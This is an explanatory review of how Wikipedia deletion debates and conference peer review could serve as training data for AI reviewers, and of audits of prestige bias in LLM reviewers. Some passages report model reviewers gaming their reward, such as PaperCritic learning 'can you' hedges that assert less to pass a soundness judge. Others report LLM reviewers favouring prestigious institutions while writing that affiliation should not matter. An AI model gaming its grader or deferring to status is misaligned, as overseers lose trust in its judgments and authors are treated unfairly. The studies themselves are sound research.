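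Later work used eight possible outcomes instead of only keep and delete. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2024), in *WiDe-analysis*, trained several models on 18,528 debates from January 2023 to July 2024. The best model was right in 79% of cases with the votes visible and 73% with them hidden. Always guessing "delete" would have been right in 54%. GPT-4o, given a few examples but no training on the task, reached 77% with the votes visible. The table gives the best model's F1 scores for the five most common outcomes.

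| Outcome | Share of test debates | F1 with votes | F1 without votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 54% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Keep | 16% | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Redirect to another article | 13% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| No consensus | 6% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Merge into another article | 6% | 0.73 | 0.59 |

Deletions are the easiest outcome to predict, partly because they are the most common. Frequency doesn't fully explain this, since the model predicts merges about as well as keeps even though merges are much rarer. Hiding the votes also barely affects its predictions of deletions, while the share of keeps it identifies falls from 74% to 41%. *Wikipedia is Not a Dictionary, Delete!* (Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke, 2025) attributes the difference to editors being more decisive when they argue for deletion. Debates that end in deletion also tend to be shorter and more one-sided. Mayfield and Black's best model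 was right in 97.3% of debates that ended in deletion after five or fewer contributions, but in 85.3% of those that ended in Keep after more than ten.

The 2025 study also covers other sites run by the Wikimedia movement, so its results show whether what a model learns on one site works on another. When choosing only between keeping and deleting, a model trained on Wikipedia's debates scored 0.76 on Wikipedia, 0.43 on Wikidata's entries, and 0.07 on Wikiquote, a collection of quotations. The sites' different deletion rates may have contributed to the very low Wikiquote score, but a model that had learned to weigh reasons should have kept more of its skill.

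Current models do much better on an easier version of the task. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 250 deletion debates, each paired with one true and one false claim about the outcome. It judged 97.4% of the claims correctly, compared with between 58% and 77% on the other five sets of debates, which included arguments before the US Supreme Court. Han and colleagues removed "voting results" from the texts but do not mention removing the individual bolded votes. If those votes remained, they would make the outcome easy to predict. The researchers also built a system that maps the speakers' arguments and computes how strongly each supports or attacks the claim. It beat the simpler methods overall, but on the deletion debates it scored 97.8%, the same as the decision model that supplied its starting estimate,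 which had left little room for improvement.

### Early votes and administrators

Deletion debates show signs of herding. Dario Taraborelli and Giovanni Luca Ciampaglia reported this in a 2010 study of 223,000 debates, and Mayfield and Black found the same pattern. When the first vote was Keep, 62.2% of debates ended in Keep, compared with 20.7% of all debates. When the first vote was Delete, 84.5% ended in deletion, compared with 63.9% of all debates.

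Mayfield and Black warn that these figures don't show influence, since good articles may attract early Keep votes. Wang (2023), in *Social and Language Influence in Wikipedia Articles for Deletion Debates*, tested whether the next voter becomes more likely to agree with the majority as votes accumulate. The preliminary results point to some "anti-herding", especially in long debates. But debates grow long because people disagree, so this may reflect which debates continue more than how voters respond to one another.

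Some late votes add little. In a debate about deleting an article on a Canadian magician, only the first vote moved Mayfield and Black's forecast by more than 0.05, and the forecast probability of deletion was already above 99% when the later voters arrived. Yet the article has since returned to Wikipedia with more content.

The verdict also depends on who takes part. Half of all contributions in the corpus came from 1,218 people. Huq and Ciampaglia cite earlier work in which the mix of editors who usually vote to keep and editors who usually vote to delete strongly predicted a debate's outcome. A model trained on signed comments could learn these habits from the usernames and use them instead of the arguments.

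Huq and Ciampaglia found that editors nominate biographies of women for deletion sooner than those of men, but take longer to agree on deleting them. An earlier study of 22,174 nominated biographies, by Francesca Tripodi, found that biographies of women were more likely to be nominated and more likely to be kept once nominated. The debates seem to correct some of the nominators' mistakes, so a model trained only on nominations would learn a worse standard for deletion than one trained on the verdicts.

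Evidence on the standing of individual editors is mixed. The clearest sign of deference comes from talk pages, where Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues, in *Echoes of Power* (2012), measured how much people echo the style of whoever they are answering. They looked at function words, such as articles, prepositions and pronouns, which carry little content of their own. For each type of word, they compared two probabilities:

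coordination = P(reply uses it | the message answered used it) − P(reply uses it)

Editors echoed administrators more than they echoed other editors. The way others echoed a person also changed when that person became an administrator, so the effect was not due only to administrators having an unusual manner.

Language models learn to predict these small words, so one trained on talk pages could reduce its loss slightly by tracking who is an administrator. But echoing someone's prepositions doesn't imply accepting their claims. Mayfield and Black cite a study of 588 deletion debates that found administrators had no significant influence on the outcomes. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke cite Xiao and Xiao (2020), who found that participants who were more identifiable tended to be more persuasive, though they also put more effort into their comments. Neither study held the content of the arguments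 fixed.

Posting more often in a deletion debate doesn't seem to help people win it. Those who posted more than twice won less than half the time, whereas those who posted once were on the winning side for 84.8% of their Delete votes and 66.7% of their Keep votes. This may be because people with weak cases have to keep defending them.

### How models apply the neutrality rule

Models might have learned Wikipedia's standards from its articles and discussions even if classifiers trained on deletion debates did not. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan et al., 2024) tested this for one part of the neutrality policy, the avoidance of biased language. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-Medium had to classify sentences as biased or neutral. Half were sentences that Wikipedia's editors had rewritten for neutrality and half were the originals, so guessing would score 50%.

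The best combination of model and prompt reached 64%. Giving the models Wikipedia's policy text or ten examples of editors' decisions made no significant difference. Given the same sentences and instructions, GPT-3.5 labeled too many sentences as biased and Mistral-Medium too few.

The models often reacted to loaded words regardless of who was using them. For example, GPT-4 flagged a sentence for presenting an opinion as fact, although the sentence only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite.

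GPT-4 was better at rewriting biased sentences, but it changed far more than the editors did. It removed 79% of the words that editors had removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were ones editors had also removed. Excluding very common words, it made about fourteen word changes per sentence, mostly additions, while editors made about four, mostly deletions.

Yet when 147 crowdworkers compared the rewrites without knowing who had written them, they chose GPT-4's as more neutral about 70% of the time. Training a model on such preferences would move it further from Wikipedia's editors. That wouldn't always be a loss, because the editors can also be wrong. One editor changed a statement that a herbal clinic "can treat" certain conditions to "treats", a stronger medical claim. One of GPT-4's versions used "claims to treat".

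These models are now old, and current ones would probably score higher, but more recent work doesn't repeat the comparison. Editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) complained that model-written text often breaks the rules on neutrality, verifiability and original research, and that its tone is too positive or promotional. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) uses models as judges of political neutrality, using a definition that draws on Wikipedia's policy. When the researchers reworded the prompt, 86.25% of the ratings stayed exactly the same. This suggests the judges are fairly consistent, but not that they agree with Wikipedia's editors.

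### Whether the habit of citing sources teaches evidence-giving

These records arguably teach models something better than agreement. Wikipedia editors expect each other to support claims with documents that anyone can open, which few other groups do. In the "Missed Call" debate, for example, an editor answered a complaint about missing references by adding some. Policy citations in deletion debates grew steadily, from fewer than one for every ten votes in the early years to almost one per vote in 2018. Mayfield and Black found that the most successful citations tended to be of narrow policies, such as the criteria for badminton players, which give other voters something definite to check. A model trained on many such exchanges might learn to ask for a source, read it and revise its answer.

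But a link to a policy is not evidence about the article. An editor may write "fails notability" after an hour of searching or none, and the comment looks the same either way. Kaffee and colleagues found that only 21.4% of English comments cite a policy, and just over 2% of German and Turkish ones. Debates also leave out most of the checking, because editors read the sources elsewhere and report what they concluded. The classifiers above did well without seeing any sources, so training a model to predict verdicts does little to teach it how to check sources.

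The debates in which administrators overruled the majority would make a useful first test. Mayfield and Black's corpus contains nearly 18,000 of them, and a model that only counts votes would get them all wrong. A better experiment would attach the cited sources to each debate and then alter them. For example, if three voters cite a long newspaper profile, the experimenter could replace it with an article that mentions the subject once and leave the comments and votes unchanged. A model that checks evidence should then become more likely to predict deletion, while one that follows the voters should make the same prediction as before.

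To test whether the habit carries over to other subjects, researchers could train one copy of a base model on deletion debates and another on the same amount of ordinary forum argument. They would then give both copies a set of claims with footnotes, where half the footnotes don't support their claims. If the first copy cites more sources than the second but catches no more of the bad footnotes, it has learned to write like a careful editor without learning to check sources.

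## Conference peer review as training data

Peer reviewers judge new work that no published source has assessed, whereas Wikipedia's editors ask whether published sources support a claim. At the large machine learning conferences, three or four reviewers each write a review of a submitted paper and score it. The authors reply, the reviewers discuss the paper and may change their scores, and an area chair, who oversees the discussion, recommends accepting or rejecting the paper.

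Much of this record is public on the website OpenReview. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) analyses 134,912 reviews of 36,113 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) from 2017 to 2025, including rejected and withdrawn ones. Other conferences publish less. In 2021 NeurIPS kept the reviews of rejected papers private unless the authors chose to release them, so a model trained on that year's public reviews would learn mostly from reviews of accepted papers.

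### One paper, two committees

In 2014, NeurIPS ran its first test of whether two committees would reach the same decisions on the same papers, using about a tenth of its submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. They both accepted the same 22 papers, and each accepted another 21 or 22 that the other rejected. A different committee would therefore have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

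Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment at NeurIPS 2021 and described it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They duplicated a random tenth of the submissions and gave each copy its own area chair and the usual number of reviewers. Submitters knew about the experiment, but the committees did not. Reviewers also did not see submitters' names, which should limit bias toward famous researchers.

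The two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The 882 papers include 118 that the authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and these count as agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6%.

Many of these papers were close calls. The disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if split decisions count as agreement when at least one committee marked its decision as borderline. But sometimes one committee found an incorrect proof or a close precedent that the other had missed. For 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions, so unanimity did not guarantee that a second group would agree.

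Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a score depends on the paper. They split the score that reviewer j gives to paper i into three parts:

score(i, j) = f(i) + b(j) + e(i, j)

In this model, f is the part of the score that all reviewers of the paper share, b is the reviewer's general generosity, and e is the reviewer's particular opinion of this paper. Their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in a single score comes from e. Averaging three reviewers raises the shared portion to about 75% (1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3)), so a model trained on average scores gets a less noisy signal than one trained on single reviews.

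Cortes and Lawrence describe the part of a score that reviewers share as objective quality, but they also point out that two committees that both judged papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and be wrong. As a check outside the committees, they counted citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

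Citations measure influence, and an influential paper can be wrong. All the accepted papers also had fairly high scores, which makes any correlation harder to see. The results suggest that reviewers can recognise weak papers better than they can rank good ones. A model that accurately predicts their scores would have the same limits.

### What discussion does to the scores

Herding seems likely in discussions among reviewers. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested whether the first person to speak sways the others. At ICML 2020, they chose 1,544 borderline papers with mixed scores and divided them at random. For 755 papers, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and then asked the least favourable one to join. For the other 789, they reversed the order. They didn't tell reviewers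 or area chairs about the experiment.

Most people who received the request complied. The most favourable reviewer opened 53% of discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. The first group had slightly fewer acceptances, 21% against 25%, whereas it should have had more if later speakers had followed the opener. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.122). Its 95% confidence interval runs from 8 percentage points fewer to 1 point more, so any advantage from a friendly opening is probably small.

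This is good evidence against one kind of herding, but it doesn't show that the judgements stayed independent, because reviewers could read one another's reviews before the discussion began. Their scores did converge in both groups, where the spread of scores on a paper fell by about a fifth while the average hardly moved.

If reviewers converge because they correct one another's mistakes, two committees that discuss the same paper separately should also move closer to each other. At NeurIPS 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only slightly, from 0.575 before the authors replied to 0.586 at the end. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a similar result from reviews of hospital care, where discussion raised agreement within pairs of reviewers but not between pairs.

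This convergence isn't visible in the public record because, as Huang explains, OpenReview replaces the first scores with the final ones. Huang built a statistical model of the scores and used it to estimate how often two committees would disagree. With four reviewers per committee, the estimate was 21.9%, below the 26.6% in the NeurIPS experiment. Huang attributes part of the error to the model treating convergence as a difference in quality between papers. Leaving out randomness in the area chairs' decisions also contributes. A language model trained on final scores could likewise learn to treat convergence as a difference in quality.

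### How developers train model reviewers

Conferences now receive more papers than their reviewers can comfortably handle, and several groups have trained models to help. The simplest approach is to imitate human reviews. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, OpenReviewer, an eight-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 79,000 expert reviews. Such a model learns which objections reviewers usually raise, whether or not those objections are right.

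Developers can also reward a model for matching the reviewers' scores. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, use this as one part of their reward:

score reward = max(0, 1 − |s − s̄| / κ)

The model's score is s, the human average is s̄, and κ is the range of the scale, which is 9 for scores from 1 to 10. Suppose a paper's central proof is wrong. One reviewer notices the error and gives the paper a 3, while three others miss it and each give the paper an 8, for an average of 6.75. A model that finds the error and gives a 3 earns 0.58. A model that misses it and gives a 7 earns 0.97. Score matching therefore favours the majority's mistake, as next-word prediction can.

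Other developers compare the text of the generated review with that of a human review. A similarity reward increases as the two become closer in wording or meaning. A preference reward is given when a judge model rates the generated review above the human one. Unlike a similarity reward, a preference reward lets the model do better than the human reviewer, but its usefulness depends on whether the judge checks the criticisms or merely favors criticisms that sound impressive.

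### Grading one criticism at a time

Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *PaperCritic*, trained a reviewer with a reward based on checking each criticism against the paper. They call a single self-contained criticism a review point. A point is sound if its premises are correct, according to the paper or to knowledge in the field. It is substantive if it raises at least a moderate concern that a main claim, or the central evidence for it, may not hold. A complaint that a paper reports no error bars is unsound if they are in a table the reviewer overlooked. A complaint about a mislabelled axis can be sound without being substantive.

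Ryu and colleagues collected 23,215 points on 989 papers submitted to ICLR between 2020 and 2023. Human reviewers wrote 62.4% of the points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the rest. The researchers dropped points that cited outside work or that didn't concern the paper's soundness. Of the remaining points, GPT-5.4 graded 27.1% as sound and substantive, 27.9% as sound but not substantive, and 45.0% as not sound. The last group combines 25.9% that were clearly unsound with 19.1% that GPT-5.4 could not settle.

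Human reviewers did worse than this average. Ryu and colleagues don't give a separate rate for them, but they report in the appendix that people wrote 81.1% of the unsound points. If "unsound" there includes the unsettled points, about 58% of the human-written points were not sound (0.811 × 45.0 / 62.4), compared with about 23% of GPT-5.2's. By the same arithmetic, only about 12% of the human points were both sound and substantive.

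These rates may be too harsh on the human reviewers. One false premise makes a whole point unsound, so a long comment with a good objection fails if it also contains one slip. GPT-5.4 may also be biased toward the writing of a closely related model. Even so, if a model were trained to imitate all the reviews equally, much of its training would be on objections that a careful reader of the paper could reject or couldn't confirm.

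PaperCritic's reward has two parts. Precision is the share of the model's points that are both sound and substantive. Recall is the share of known good points about the paper, the reference points, that the model also raises. A generated point counts as a match only if it makes essentially the same criticism at least as specifically. The reward is the F1 score of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

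Suppose a model writes eight points about a paper, and four of them are sound and substantive. Its precision is 0.50. If the paper has six reference points and the model raises two of them, its recall is 0.33 and its F1 is 0.40. A model that wrote one safe, correct point that matched a reference would have a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.17, for an F1 of 0.29. A correct criticism that nobody had raised before would count toward precision but not recall.

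For the main experiment, Ryu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a small open model already trained as an assistant. They first fine-tuned it on the sound and substantive points, then applied reinforcement learning with the F1 reward. A second small model, which they had trained to reproduce GPT-5.4's soundness judgements, checked the premises during training. A larger Qwen model judged substantiveness and matched the points to the references.

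### How PaperCritic compares with other training

The table gives F1 scores (from 0 to 100) for versions of the same four-billion-parameter model, tested on 100 papers that Ryu and colleagues kept out of training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses.

| Training | What the model learns to do | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 11.2 |
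| Supervised fine-tuning | Reproduce sound and substantive points | 16.6 |
| DPO | Favour reviews with sounder or more substantive points | 17.1 |
| RL with a preference reward | Beat human-written points in a judge model's opinion | 23.7 |
| RL with a similarity reward | Share wording with sound and substantive points | 23.7 |
| PaperCritic | Make sound, substantive points and cover the references | 45.1 |

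PaperCritic had an advantage in this comparison, because the test measures almost exactly what its reward trained it to do. Supervised fine-tuning used only the points that GPT-5.4 had approved, and the DPO and RL versions all started from that fine-tuned model. The gap therefore suggests that showing a model good criticisms works much less well than checking the ones it writes itself. It doesn't measure the harm from imitating ordinary human reviews.

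Among larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 39.3 and Claude Opus 5 scored 39.1. Claude raised 73.8% of the reference points, but only 29.3% of its points were sound and substantive. With 100 test papers, PaperCritic's lead over DeepSeek could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.75 to 12.62.

Reinforcement learning also gave PaperCritic some verbal habits. The phrase "can you" appeared in none of its points after fine-tuning but in 71.9% after reinforcement learning, when "but it is unclear that" appeared in 41.9%. GPT-5.4 judged points with "can you" sound 15.5 percentage points more often than those without it. A request for evidence asserts less than an accusation, so it gives a judge less to mark as false, although GPT-5.4 was told that polite wording doesn't excuse a false premise. Points with the phrase also matched the references more often, so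 the habit isn't pure evasion, but some of PaperCritic's higher precision may come from asserting less.

### Removing parts of the reward

Ryu and colleagues retrained the model with parts of the reward missing, to see which parts mattered.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| No reference points | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| No soundness check | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
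| No substantiveness check | 52.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |
| Precision measured by matching to reference points | 22.3 | 47.5 | 25.7 |

When the reward left out the reference points, the model made mostly good criticisms but covered few of the known problems. That reward gave it no reason to look for different faults once it had found a kind of point that passed. When the reward left out the soundness check, the model raised slightly more of the known problems than before, but about seven in eight of its points failed that check. It had learned which topics critics of such a paper raise, but it had not learned to get the facts right.

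The last row is the most relevant to training on records. There, a point counted toward precision only if it matched a reference, so nothing checked the model's premises against the paper. The model still covered nearly as many references as PaperCritic, but its precision fell by more than half. Matching new criticisms to a record, even one that contains only good criticisms, was a poor substitute for checking each one.

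The quality of the check also mattered. F1 fell to 19.7 when Ryu and colleagues used a version of the small soundness judge that lacked the special training and whose verdicts had essentially no correlation with GPT-5.4's.

These results show that PaperCritic needed both a list of problems to find and an independent check on what it wrote. They provide less evidence about the value of human deliberation, because the reference list consists mostly of criticisms that one language model wrote and another selected. GPT-5.2 wrote 72.8% of the sound and substantive points.

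### Code, contracts and stories

Ryu and colleagues then tested the model on kinds of review it had not been trained for. The figures for stories are the percentage in which the model pointed out the main problem, and the other figures are F1 scores.

| Task | Before training | After fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in Nature-family journals | 22.7 | 26.8 | 58.7 |
| Code changes | 7.2 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
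| Legal contracts | 13.8 | 8.9 | 20.1 |
| Short stories | 78.0 | 74.0 | 90.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning helped a little with journal papers and hurt everywhere else. On code, the model found 1.0% of the problems that human reviewers had raised, down from 8.9%. It had probably learned the typical content of an ICLR review, which helps little with reading a code change. Reinforcement learning more than made up the loss on all three tasks.

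The contract and story tests are the most informative because researchers planted the faults, so the right answer didn't depend on what a group of reviewers had noticed. The contracts contained 298 deliberate conflicts with the law, and the stories were copies of sound stories, altered to introduce faults. The code test has a weaker standard, since a correct comment counts as a failure if no human reviewer made it.

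On contracts, recall rose from 15.0% before training to 37.3% after reinforcement learning, while precision rose only from 13.7% to 14.7%. The code results show the same pattern. The model seems to have learned to look for more problems rather than to make more accurate criticisms. Ryu and colleagues didn't run the preference-trained or similarity-trained models on these tasks, so the transfer could come mostly from reinforcement learning on reviews in general rather than from the soundness check.

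### Whether GPT-5.4 can supply the truth

The obvious objection to PaperCritic is that it relies on another model, GPT-5.4, to judge soundness. To test those judgments, Ryu and colleagues asked three doctoral students with experience in AI research to grade 226 points on seven papers. When the label was whether a point was both sound and substantive, the correlation between GPT-5.4 and the students averaged 0.624, and the correlation between pairs of students averaged 0.597. For soundness alone, the figures were 0.654 and 0.640. GPT-5.4 therefore agreed with these students about as well as they agreed with each other.

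This answers part of the objection, because the students and GPT-5.4 were answering a narrower question than whether a paper deserves acceptance. Anyone can check whether a paper reports error bars or tests the baseline that a reviewer calls missing, so the labels for such points come close to ground truth. But agreement between judges is still consensus, and they could all misunderstand the same proof, so the label for a disputed assumption in a theorem is closer to a vote.

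A more serious weakness is that GPT-5.4 labelled the training data, taught the small soundness judge and graded the test. PaperCritic could have learned GPT-5.4's errors and scored higher for repeating them. Ryu and colleagues regraded PaperCritic and its two strongest large rivals with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and PaperCritic scored 44.4 against about 33 for the others. So its lead over them doesn't depend solely on errors specific to GPT-5.4, though the two graders may share some errors. The team did not regrade the other training methods.

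The finished reviewer has had little human evaluation. Seven experts each compared PaperCritic's review of one paper with DeepSeek's, and five preferred PaperCritic's. Each expert also picked the five best points from the two reviews, and 19 of the 35 points came from PaperCritic, which is close to an even split.

### Other checks on a reviewer's claims

Planted errors would provide a better test, and Fang and colleagues used them. ProReviewer, their eight-billion-parameter model, reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims to verify, open questions and findings. Every strength or weakness in its final review must cite entries in the log. Training rewards the model for matching the average human score, and also for technical depth and references to concrete content in the paper, both rated by a judge model.

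ProReviewer reported only 27% of the logical errors inserted into papers, though that was more than the best rival's 21%. The reward probably doesn't explain ProReviewer's advantage. Fang and colleagues trained a version of an earlier system, ReviewRL, with the same reward functions, and its reviews earned an average quality rating of 0.49, compared with 0.57 for ProReviewer's. They credit the difference mainly to how ProReviewer investigates a paper. An audit found that the log entries ProReviewer cited supported 98.3% of its review points, and that 87.2% of those entries were faithful to the paper.

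In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) reward a model for output similar in meaning to expert reviews. They also check its citations against a log of its literature searches, which discourages invented references. A real citation can still accompany a bad argument, as policy links can in Wikipedia's deletion debates. Su and colleagues also left final scores out of the training data because reviewers often change them in discussion, so the scores may no longer match the original criticisms.

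Training can reward a model for agreeing with the evidence it is given. In *REM-CTX*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2026) gave a reviewing model machine-written notes on a paper's figures and novelty. They rewarded it partly for how many of its sentences on those subjects were consistent with the notes, and partly on a broader score for the review's content. During training, the model's criticism tended to fall as its agreement with the novelty notes rose. If the notes wrongly describe an idea as new, a model that disputes them loses part of its reward even though it is right.

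## Whether model reviewers favour prestigious authors

Conference reviewers often can't see who wrote a paper, but a model assessing a signed preprint has the authors' names. If the model scores the paper higher because an author works at Harvard, that is status deference. The studies of Wikipedia administrators could not isolate this effect because the people they compared also made different arguments.

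Researchers can isolate the effect of an author's prestige with an audit, a method economists developed to study hiring by sending employers the same résumé under different names. For peer review, researchers give a model the same manuscript many times, changing only the author's name and institution. Apart from random variation between runs, any difference in the scores must come from those changes. The method suits models better than people because an employer would notice repeated copies of a résumé, while a model that receives each request separately isn't affected by the others.

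### What human reviewers do when they see names

Reviewers know who wrote a paper in single-blind review but not in double-blind review, so a journal can measure the effect of names by assigning papers to the two procedures at random. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Rebecca Blank's 1991 report of such a trial at the *American Economic Review*. Double-blind review significantly lowered the acceptance rate of authors from top-ranked institutions.

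Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) report in *Bias at the Borderline* that other experiments also found that reviewers favour famous authors and top institutions when they can see the names. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) point out in *Need or Reputation?* that the size and consistency of the effect vary across fields and methods. These experiments may understate the effect, because reviewers often recognise established authors even when the names are hidden.

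### GPT-4o-mini as editor and reviewer

Howell and colleagues audited GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, using ten recent papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The model could identify who had written six of them, so the researchers altered the titles and abstracts until it no longer could. They then attributed each paper to one of 40 invented authors at one of four universities. These were Harvard, Stanford and two less prestigious public universities in the same states, Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus.

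Acting as an editor, the model scored each paper from 1 to 100 and decided whether to reject it without review. Acting as a specialist reviewer, it gave a score, wrote comments and recommended a decision. The model performed each of the five tasks 50 times for every combination of author, university and paper. Another 500 anonymous trials per task brought the total to 402,500 responses.

In the researchers' regression, the reviewer rejected a named white man at Harvard or Stanford 1.7 percentage points less often than an anonymous author, a difference equal to about a quarter of the average rejection rate of 6.7%. Most of this difference was not due to prestige, since the reviewer still rejected a white man at one of the less prestigious universities 1.2 points less often than an anonymous author.

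The drop could also be due to chance. About 41 of the 500 anonymous trials ended in rejection, and sampling error could move the rejection rate by about two percentage points in either direction. Howell and colleagues report a much smaller margin of error, but they calculate it by grouping the trials by author name. This method is unreliable for this comparison because all the anonymous trials fall into a single group.

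The comparison between universities is more reliable, because each group has 40,000 trials per task. The editor scored papers from the less prestigious universities 1.0% lower, and the reviewer scored them 0.6% lower. On a paper that would otherwise score 85, a 1% penalty is less than one point. The reviewer also rejected papers from these universities 0.5 percentage points more often, a difference that was barely significant (p = 0.045).

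Howell and colleagues also ran many subgroup tests. With 65 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 96%, so they used Holm's correction. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/65, the next with 0.05/64, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. They applied the correction separately to the tests by field and to the tests of whether prestige changes the effect of gender or race. The table gives the main results.

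| Comparison | Outcome | Difference | Survived correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low against high prestige, physical sciences | Editor's score | −0.5% | Yes |
| Low against high prestige, biological sciences | Editor's score | −1.1% | Yes |
| Low against high prestige, social sciences | Editor's score | −1.7% | Yes |
| Low against high prestige, physical sciences | Reviewer's score | −0.5% | Yes |
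| Low against high prestige, biological sciences | Reviewer's score | −1.1% | No |
| Low against high prestige, social sciences | Reviewer's score | −0.1% | No |
| Low against high prestige, biological sciences | Reviewer's rejections | +1.6 points | No |
| Women's gap with men, low against high prestige | Reviewer's score | −0.6% | Yes |
| Women's gap with men, low against high prestige | Reviewer's rejections | +1.6 points | Yes |

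More than half of the contrast in the last two rows comes from Harvard and Stanford, where the model reviewer rejected women 1.0 point less often than men. At the other two universities, it rejected women 0.6 points more often than men. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own after correction.

All ten papers had passed review at a leading journal, so few were close to rejection. A penalty of less than a point would matter more for borderline papers.

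### The careers a model invents

To investigate where the penalty comes from, Howell and colleagues asked another small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-nano, to write CVs for the same invented authors. It wrote five for each combination of name, university and field, 8,000 in total. Since the prompts described no career, the differences between the CVs reflect what the model associates with a name and an institution.

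The researchers estimate that the model gave authors at the less prestigious universities about 37% as many publications and about 26% as many citations as those at Harvard and Stanford. It was also far less likely to give them tenure, a permanent post, although tenure is actually more common at universities that do less research. The model may have learned a general link between prestige and success instead of the actual figures, perhaps because both tenure and Harvard appear often in text about successful academics.

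These associations don't automatically affect reviews. The CVs also disadvantaged women. In them, 31.1% of women and 54.6% of men had tenure, compared with 40.8% of women and 53.7% of men among full-time American faculty. Yet in the reviews, gender had an overall effect of 0.3% or less on every score. Howell and colleagues suggest that later training may have corrected for gender and race but not for prestige. That is plausible, but they used different models for the CVs and the reviews, and had no version from before that training to compare.

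### Stated ratings and token probabilities

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, audited nine models on 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half accepted and half rejected. They attributed each paper to eight highly ranked institutions, such as MIT and Tsinghua, and eight lower-ranked ones, such as Savannah State and the University of Lagos. The invented authors had names typical of the institution's country.

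For the seven open models, they recorded two kinds of rating. The stated rating is the whole number from 1 to 10 that the model writes. The token-level rating uses the probability that the model gave to each possible number:

token-level rating = Σ r × p(r)

Suppose a model gives a paper from MIT a 60% chance of being rated 6 and a 40% chance of being rated 7, and gives the same paper from Lagos chances of 70% and 30%. The model writes 6 both times, but the token-level ratings are 6.4 and 6.3.

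The table shows results for five of the models on accepted papers, comparing each paper under a highly ranked institution with the same paper under a lower-ranked one. The last column leaves out ties.

| Model | Rating | Higher-ranked institution wins | Lower-ranked institution wins | Tie | Higher-ranked share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | Stated | 4.3% | 1.5% | 94.2% | 74% |
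| Ministral 8B | Token-level | 68.6% | 26.6% | 4.8% | 72% |
| QwQ 32B | Stated | 22.7% | 9.8% | 67.5% | 70% |
| QwQ 32B | Token-level | 49.8% | 29.6% | 20.5% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Stated | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Token-level | 56.8% | 27.7% | 15.5% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | Stated | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% | 77% |
| GPT-4o mini | Stated | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% | 71% |

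Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that later training may hide biases that remain in the token probabilities, but rounding is a simpler explanation for much of the pattern. Whole-number ratings produce many ties, while token-level ratings have two decimal places, so a difference of 0.01 counts as a win. Excluding ties, the preference for highly ranked institutions is weaker in the token-level ratings than in the whole-number ratings in 12 of the 14 comparisons (seven models, with accepted and rejected papers separate). The token-level ratings reveal small preferences in many more papers, but they don't show a stronger hidden preference.

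Small preferences can still matter if a conference uses finer-grained ratings. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each possible rating, on papers that were identical except for an added statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. In a simulated conference that accepted the top 27.4% of papers, an additional 13% of the accepted papers lost their place because of the statement when the conference used Jev's most likely rating. When it used the probability-weighted average, the figure was 77%, because many papers were just above the threshold.

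Differences between countries don't fully explain the preferences that Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured. In Gemini's stated ratings, the Technical University of Munich beat lower-ranked institutions in 26.4% of comparisons, while the University of Rostock, also in Germany, beat higher-ranked ones in 11.5%. The models also gave higher ratings to authors with 100 publications at top venues than to authors with none.

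Some reviews mentioned the author's institution. QwQ wrote that an affiliation with Carnegie Mellon was "a good sign". In another review, it wrote that Savannah State might not be a top institution but that this shouldn't affect the review, and gave the paper a 7. It gave the same paper an 8 when the author was from Tsinghua. The difference in a single pair could be due to chance, but it illustrates why a model's statement that affiliation shouldn't affect its review is weak evidence that it won't.

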